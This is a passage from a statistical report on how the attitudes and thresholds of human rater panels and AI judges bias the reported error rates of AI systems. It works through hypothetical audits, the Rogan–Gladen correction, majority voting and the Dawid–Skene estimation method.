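| 30–49 | 47% | 8% too low | 51% | 2% too low |
| 50–64 | 56% | 10% too high | 47% | 10% too low |
| 65 and over | 59% | 16% too high | 59% | 13% too high |

In 2024, the test would have excluded many young adults. Two years later, it would slightly favour them. An evaluator who used the same question in both years and saw the ratings change couldn't be sure whether the AI had changed or the raters had. (Pew's question is about AI in daily life, so a test about the accuracy of AI outputs might produce a different pattern.)

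Choosing sceptical raters can also change the balance of men and women on a panel. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, women rated the AI's fairness, its accuracy and their own reliance on it about a fifth of a standard deviation lower than men did. If attitudes differ by that much, the most sceptical quarter of a pool with equal numbers of men and women would be about 56% women. A gap of half a standard deviation would make it 66%.

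How much a panel's gender balance matters depends on the task. Suppose women rate 30% of a chatbot's replies as offensive and men 22%. A panel with equal numbers of women and men would report 26%, and one with 56% women would report about 26.5%. That difference is negligible, but a screen that selected raters strongly on several characteristics at once could produce a larger one.

The effect on raters' education levels is harder to assess. Novotny and colleagues found a link between digital competency and favourable views of AI, so a test that selects sceptical raters might also remove some of the people who are most at ease with technology. But digital competency is not the same as education, and the size of this side effect would depend on the group the evaluator recruits from.

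#### Experts and volunteers

An evaluator can also choose raters who favour AI without meaning to. The Next Web (2026) reports a 2024 Pew survey in which 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. This supports Beck and colleagues' worry about AI researchers checking AI outputs, though optimism about AI's effect on the country doesn't necessarily make someone careless when checking a particular answer.

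People who volunteer to evaluate AI may also like it more than most people do. Among US adults, 52% are more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% are more excited than concerned. If the excited group volunteered three times as often as the concerned group, and people with equal feelings volunteered twice as often, concerned people would make up 34% of the volunteers. These volunteering rates are hypothetical. Real ones are hard to find because few evaluators survey people who then don't take part, as Beck and colleagues did.

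In the Joint Research Centre's study, 13 of the professionals volunteered for interviews after the experiment, and they generally took a positive view of using AI at work. They may have been keener on AI than the professionals who didn't volunteer. There were too few volunteers to show this, but it would be risky to treat their opinions as typical of the profession.

### What screened and mixed panels give up

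Screening is useful because careless raters add noise, and a developer comparing this month's model with last month's needs ratings that don't depend on who was working. A small, well-trained group is also easier to instruct. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Clear instructions like these can settle some questions of value openly, instead of leaving them to whoever the company hires.

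The members of a screened panel can agree with each other and still be one-sided. PLLuM's developers credit their selection process with helping to produce high agreement between raters. But people who all agree with the same experts will also tend to agree with each other, so their agreement is only weak evidence that other people would accept their ratings.

Adding more raters of the same kind doesn't remove a bias they share. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.9 points, roughly that of the recommendation ratings for the AI-labelled stories, the average of 40 independent raters has a standard error of 0.30 points. With 400 raters, it falls to about 0.10. But if all 400 are sceptics who take 1.3 points off anything with an AI label, the average will still be 1.3 points too low.

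Raters can also pick up a shared bias from their work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that large AI companies often use a few vendors for labelling. People who have spent hours labelling harmful content might then be more cautious when they rank responses in their next job. The paper treats this as a plausible hypothesis and proposes looking for signs of it, such as ratings that drift during a session or change for many raters at once after a new rule. Researchers can check for some of these signs only if the data identify individual raters, and companies typically don't report what else their raters have worked on.

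A mixed panel can show how sceptics and people who like AI differ in their ratings, provided that the evaluator records the raters' attitudes. Suppose 80 raters who like AI give a chatbot an average of 4.8 out of 7, and 20 sceptics give it 3.5. The overall average is 4.5. If half of the chatbot's users are sceptics, the evaluator can weight the two groups equally, which gives about 4.2. Readers learn more from the two groups' separate averages than from either combined figure. Without the record of attitudes, the evaluator would have only the 4.5 and could not correct it.

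Comparing sceptics with other raters is more expensive because it requires large groups. If each person rates one output and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a half-point difference takes about 140 raters in each group. The evaluator must also ask personal questions and protect the answers. When raters are divided, their average rating may suit none of them. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text affects a minority group more than others, raters from that group should perhaps count for more. Sampling methods cannot settle that choice because it depends on values.

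Variety among raters is also less useful when a question has a right answer that depends on knowledge, as with the BlackBerry table. If the work mixes such questions with contested ones, an evaluator could give everyone an entry test of care and knowledge that uses only items with clear answers. The people who pass can still differ in their values and in their views of AI. Assigning outputs to raters at random also helps. If sceptics mostly receive the chatbot's medical answers and enthusiasts mostly receive its recipes, nobody can tell whether a low score came from the rater or from the answer.

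## What a sceptical panel does to an audit's reported error rate

If an audit counts every flag as an error, the reviewers' false alarms become part of the system's reported error rate. When outputs have right answers, anyone who knows the reviewers' hit and false-alarm rates can calculate how much this affects that rate.

Suppose an auditor has 2,000 outputs from an AI system, 100 of them wrong, and gives each output to one reviewer. Panel A consists of people like the hypothetical sceptic A, who flag 85% of wrong outputs and 25% of right ones. Panel B consists of people like B, who view AI more favourably and flag 70% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones.

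| Panel | Wrong outputs flagged (of 100) | Right outputs flagged (of 1,900) | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 475 | 560 of 2,000 = 28% |
| B | 70 | 190 | 260 of 2,000 = 13% |

The true error rate is 5%, so panel A reports more than five times the true figure and panel B more than twice. Only 15% of A's flags and 27% of B's are on outputs that are actually wrong. With p for the true error rate, the calculation is:

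reported rate = p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for medical tests, where a hit is a positive result in someone who has the disease.

Panel A would report an error rate of 25%, and panel B 10%, even if the system never made a mistake. Checking more outputs would make these estimates more precise but would not remove the bias.

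A panel can also report too few errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that when language models grade other models' answers, the direction of the bias depends on the true rate. The same is true of human panels. Panel A's misses and false alarms cancel out when the true error rate is 62.5%. It reports too many errors below that rate and too few above it. For panel B, the turning point is 25%.

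### Which panel is more accurate?

A flags 15 more of every 100 wrong outputs than B does, and 15 more of every 100 right ones. So A makes more correct decisions than B only if wrong outputs outnumber right ones.

| True error rate | A's correct decisions | B's correct decisions | A reports | B reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.5% | 89% | 28% | 13% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 55% | 40% |
| 57% (four in seven) | 81% | 79% | 59% | 44% |

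The last row has the same mix as Beck and colleagues' emissions study, where four of the seven scored values were wrong. With that mix, panel A is slightly more accurate than panel B and reports almost exactly the true error rate. Someone who chose sceptics because of such a result and then had them audit a system with a 5% error rate would get the less accurate panel and a reported rate 23 percentage points too high.

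Panel A could still be the right choice if missed errors do enough harm. In the audit of 2,000 outputs, it catches 15 more errors than panel B and raises 285 more false alarms, or 19 for each extra error caught. If a false alarm takes up two minutes of a colleague's time, A is the better choice when a missed error would do more harm than the loss of 38 minutes. A slightly wrong product description would rarely do that much harm. The rarer the errors, the more harmful a miss has to be to justify choosing A. At a true error rate of 1%, each extra error caught comes with 99 extra false alarms.

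### Comparing two systems

A panel's bias only partly cancels out when an auditor compares two systems. If one system is wrong 5% of the time and another 10%, panel A reports 28% and 31%, and panel B reports 13% and 16%. Both panels rank the systems correctly, but they report a gap of 3 points instead of 5. Each panel's hit rate is 60 points above its false-alarm rate, so the reported gap is 60% of the true gap.

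The second system makes twice as many errors as the first, but the two would look nearly the same in panel A's report. The false alarms also make the gap harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the auditor would need about 430 outputs from each system if the reviewers made no mistakes, 2,200 with panel B and 3,600 with panel A.

Changing panels between audits is riskier. If a company cut its actual error rate from 10% to 5% but switched from panel B to panel A, its reported rate would rise from 16% to 28%.

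The ranking can also reverse with a single panel if its members treat the two sources differently. Suppose an auditor compares AI outputs with people's work, and the reviewers know which is which. They flag AI outputs at their usual rates but need more evidence before they flag a person's work. If their d′ stays the same, they might flag 75% of people's wrong outputs and 15% of the right ones.

| Source | True error rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Reported rate |
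|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 85% | 25% | 28% |
| People | 8% | 75% | 15% | 20% |

The people made more errors, but the audit shows the opposite. A much smaller difference in treatment would also distort the result. If the reviewers flagged 23% of people's correct outputs instead of 25%, the two sources would appear to have about the same error rate.

These rates are hypothetical, and an AI label doesn't always make people more critical. Todasco and Cesare's less favourable readers seemed to mark a story down when they thought an AI had written it, but the Greek teachers corrected a harsh mark less when they thought an AI had given it.

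### Correcting the reported rate

Solving the formula for p gives a correction:

p = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

For panel A this is (28 − 25) / (85 − 25) and for panel B it is (13 − 10) / (70 − 10), both of which equal 5%. Epidemiologists call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978).

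So a panel's scepticism need not distort the result if the auditor knows both rates. But small mistakes in the rates have large effects. If the auditor believes that panel A's false-alarm rate is 22% instead of 25%, the corrected error rate is 6 / 63, or about 9.5%, nearly twice the true figure. A mistake of 3 points in panel B's false-alarm rate would have the same effect, but B's rate is easier to measure, because a test with 200 right outputs measures a 10% false-alarm rate to within about 4 points and a 25% rate to within about 6.

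If the auditor estimates both rates by testing each panel on 200 planted errors and 200 right outputs, Edwards and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points for panel A's corrected figure of 5%, and about 7 for panel B's. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, because 95% of the audited outputs are right. Lee and colleagues recommend choosing the mix of test items accordingly. Testing panel A on 380 right outputs and 20 wrong ones would reduce its margin to about 8 points.

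Experts have to establish the right answers for those 400 test outputs. If they instead checked 400 randomly chosen audited outputs, they could estimate the error rate directly, with a margin of about 2 points. The correction is therefore a poor use of experts' time for a single audit with reviewers like A or B. Lee and colleagues tested seven AI judges on a chatbot benchmark and got a similar result. No judge was accurate enough for its corrected verdicts to give a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone, though one judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

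*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the Rogan–Gladen estimator with methods that start from the experts' answers and use the other verdicts only to refine them. These methods are more precise, but panel A's flags would reduce the experts' margin only from 2.1 points to about 2.0.

#### When the correction gives impossible answers

In Edwards and colleagues' worked example, 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The researchers took the test's error rates from an earlier study, in which it detected 208 of 221 infections and gave one false positive among 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The corrected estimate depends heavily on that one false positive. It would have been 5.7% with none and about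 −1% with two.

Audits of AI have the same problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that three of four corrected rates for one film catalogue fell below zero because one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three labels. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated checker flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The formula can't recover defects from a reported rate of zero, whatever hit rate the auditor enters.

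An auditor can save money by measuring a panel's rates once and using them in many audits, but only if the rates stay the same. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the error rate changes, as long as the judge's own rates don't. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies on the judge's rates staying the same when it applies rates from 164 checked pairs of comments to 65,704 pairs that an AI had classified.

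The assumption is less safe for people, whose hit and false-alarm rates can change when errors are rare, as they did for the radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues. Reviewers with the radiologists' rates from normal work (70% hits and 20% false alarms) would report a 22.5% error rate for a system whose true rate is 5%. If the auditor corrected that figure using the rates from the laboratory session, where cancers were common (88% and 27%), the corrected error rate would be about −7%.

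#### Each source needs its own rates

An auditor comparing AI outputs with people's work can also misuse the correction by measuring the reviewers' rates only on AI outputs and applying them to both. The corrected error rate for people's work would then be (20 − 25) / 60, or about −8%. Using the reviewers' rates for people's work gives the true 8%. Edwards and colleagues likewise correct each group with its own rates unless there is reason to think the rates are the same.

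*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which an AI judge graded two language models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was right 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same pair of rates widened that gap to 33 points.

The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its hit rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by only 9 points for Gemma, compared with 38 for Qwen. The formula divides by this gap, so when the gap is small, errors in the rates have a much larger effect on the result. Correcting each system's results separately removed the confident wrong answer but left an interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. Fiedler recommends measuring the gap for each system before comparing them, and making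 a weaker claim if the gap is small or varies a lot between systems.

### Letting several reviewers vote

So far each output has had one reviewer. If three reviewers like A check every output independently, the reported error rate depends on how many of them must flag an output to reject it.

| Flags needed | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Reported rate (true rate 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 99.7% | 58% | 60% |
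| Two of three | 94% | 16% | 20% |
| All three | 61% | 2% | 5% |

A majority vote raises the hit rate and lowers the false alarm rate, which no change of threshold could do for a single reviewer. The reported error rate is still about four times the true one. Requiring all three reviewers to flag an output gives nearly the right total, but this is partly luck, because the misses and remaining false alarms balance at this error rate. A majority vote of three reviewers like B would catch 78% of errors, wrongly flag 3% of correct outputs, and report an error rate of 6.6%.

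These figures assume that reviewers make mistakes independently, but people who check the same material rarely do. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, combined the separate judgements of 101 radiologists on 182 mammograms in random groups. Single radiologists averaged 76.2% hits and 33.6% false alarms. Depending on how many votes the researchers required, groups of five could reach 86.1% hits with about the same false alarms as one person, or cut false alarms to 22.6% with about the same hits. If the errors had been independent, a simple majority of five would have reached roughly 91% hits and 21% false alarms at the same time.

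*Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found that majority decisions by groups of three or five clearly reduced false alarms on images of the spine, but hits increased significantly only with groups of seven or more.

#### What shared errors do

A vote can make things worse, as it does for BlackBerry's emissions table. About 79% of Beck and colleagues' participants flagged its correct value, so a majority of three participants would flag it about 89% of the time.

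Suppose that a fifth of a system's right outputs are deceptive in this way. Reviewers like A flag 79% of these and 11.5% of the other right outputs, so their overall false-alarm rate is still 25%. A majority vote of three would lower it only to about 21%, instead of 16%. Larger panels would stay at about 20%, because they would flag nearly every deceptive output. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general rule that, however many people vote, a majority will be wrong in every case where something they share makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right.

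If k reviewers' errors have an average correlation of r, the reviewers are equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine AI models that judged how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors correlated at 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if they had judged independently.

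Human panels did better. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, assuming the annotators were interchangeable. A panel chosen for one attitude may well be equivalent to fewer, but people with different attitudes can still lack the same knowledge, as with the BlackBerry table.

Reviewers should also vote before they see each other's flags. *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (2024) compared a majority vote among independent annotators with a sequential procedure, in which others checked the first annotator's work in turn. The sequential procedure produced more false alarms. Misses did not differ, probably because some objects were too obscure for anyone to find.

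### Estimating reviewers' rates without an answer key

If several reviewers check the same outputs, their disagreements contain some information about how each of them works. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. For an audit, the method works roughly like this:

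1. Take the majority's verdict on each output as a provisional answer.
2. Use these answers to estimate each reviewer's hit and false-alarm rates.
3. Recalculate the probability that each output is wrong, giving less weight to a flag from someone who flags a lot of right outputs.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

Dawid and Skene's method suits a panel whose members have different thresholds, because it estimates hits and false alarms separately for each person. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated annotators whose error rates depended on the true answer. A majority vote of three annotators recovered 79.4% of the true labels, while Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.1%.

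However, the basic method assumes that reviewers' errors are independent given the true answer. If all the sceptics wrongly flag the same outputs, the method will treat their agreement as evidence that these outputs are wrong and underrate a reviewer who correctly accepts them. Kohli found that the method did slightly worse than a plain majority on the sentence task, at 70.7% compared with 72.0%. *JABER* (2026) proposes a method for teams of people and AI judges that considers both a correct label and a shared bias as possible explanations for agreement while more judgements come in.

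Dawid and Skene's method also assumes that each question has a right answer. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied it to ratings of whether chatbot conversations were safe, which people can reasonably disagree about. The method counted legitimate disagreement as incompetence and pushed the results towards "unsafe".

### Having experts check the flags

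A more direct remedy is to count a flag as an error only after an expert confirms it. In the audit of 2,000 outputs, this would change the figures a great deal:

| Panel | Flags to check | Confirmed errors | Confirmed error rate | Errors among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 560 | 85 | 4.3% | 15 |
| B | 260 | 70 | 3.5% | 30 |

If the experts make no mistakes, false alarms no longer affect the result, and panel A comes closer to the true 5%. But panel A gives the experts more than twice as many flags to check, and both panels' confirmed rates are too low because nobody has looked for the errors the panels missed. Walter explains in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited* that medical researchers have the same difficulty because they usually confirm only positive results.

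The experts can estimate the misses by also checking a random sample of the accepted outputs. With 200 of these, panel A's audit would take 760 expert checks and have a margin of roughly 0.9 points. If the experts did the same 760 checks with panel B, they would have time for 500 accepted outputs, and the margin would again be about 0.9 points. Once experts check both the flags and a sample of the rest, the panel's attitude hardly matters to the reported rate. (With no panel at all, 760 random checks would give a margin of about 1.2 points.)

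If two reviewers have checked everything, an auditor can estimate the total number of errors with less work from the overlap between their confirmed errors. Suppose one finds 85 errors, the other finds 70, and 60 are the same. The second reviewer found 60 of the first one's 85, or about 71%. If the two work independently, the second reviewer's 70 errors are also about 71% of the total, so the total is about 99. If both tend to miss the same difficult errors, the overlap will be larger and the estimate too low.

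### Mixing panels and hiding the source

A mixed panel on its own only averages the reviewers' biases. If half of the reviewers are like A and half like B, and each group checks a random half of the outputs, the audit reports an error rate of 20.5%. Reporting the groups separately, as 28% and 13%, shows that they disagree but not which figure is closer to the truth. With these two kinds of reviewer, the two rates would differ by 15 points whatever the true error rate was.

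Hiding who produced each output helps when an audit compares AI with people. If reviewers who can't tell the sources apart flag 80% of wrong outputs and 20% of right ones, they will report error rates of 23% for the AI and 24.8% for the people. The ranking is correct again, although both figures are still far too high. In an audit of a single AI system, there is usually no source to hide.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* provides some evidence on hiding the source, though from an AI judge. The judge could not see which model had produced a title, and its bias was about the same for titles from its own vendor's model (−0.041) as for those from the other models (−0.039). The paper did not test a judge that knew the source, so hiding it may have made no difference. The people who labelled the titles could see the judge's verdict, which may have influenced their answers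 in its favour.

### What the audit should report

Fiedler's checklist for AI judges works equally well for human panels. It requires the auditor to report both error rates with their intervals, whether the result is raw or corrected, how they measured the rates, and whether they did so separately for each system.

For panel A, the report could state that reviewers flagged 28% of the outputs. It could add that, in a test, they flagged 85% of 200 planted errors and 25% of 200 correct outputs, which gives a corrected error rate of 5% (95% interval 0% to 15%). For panel B, the flagged share would be 13% and the corrected rate 5% (0% to 12%). Readers who saw only the flagged shares would think the panels had audited different systems.
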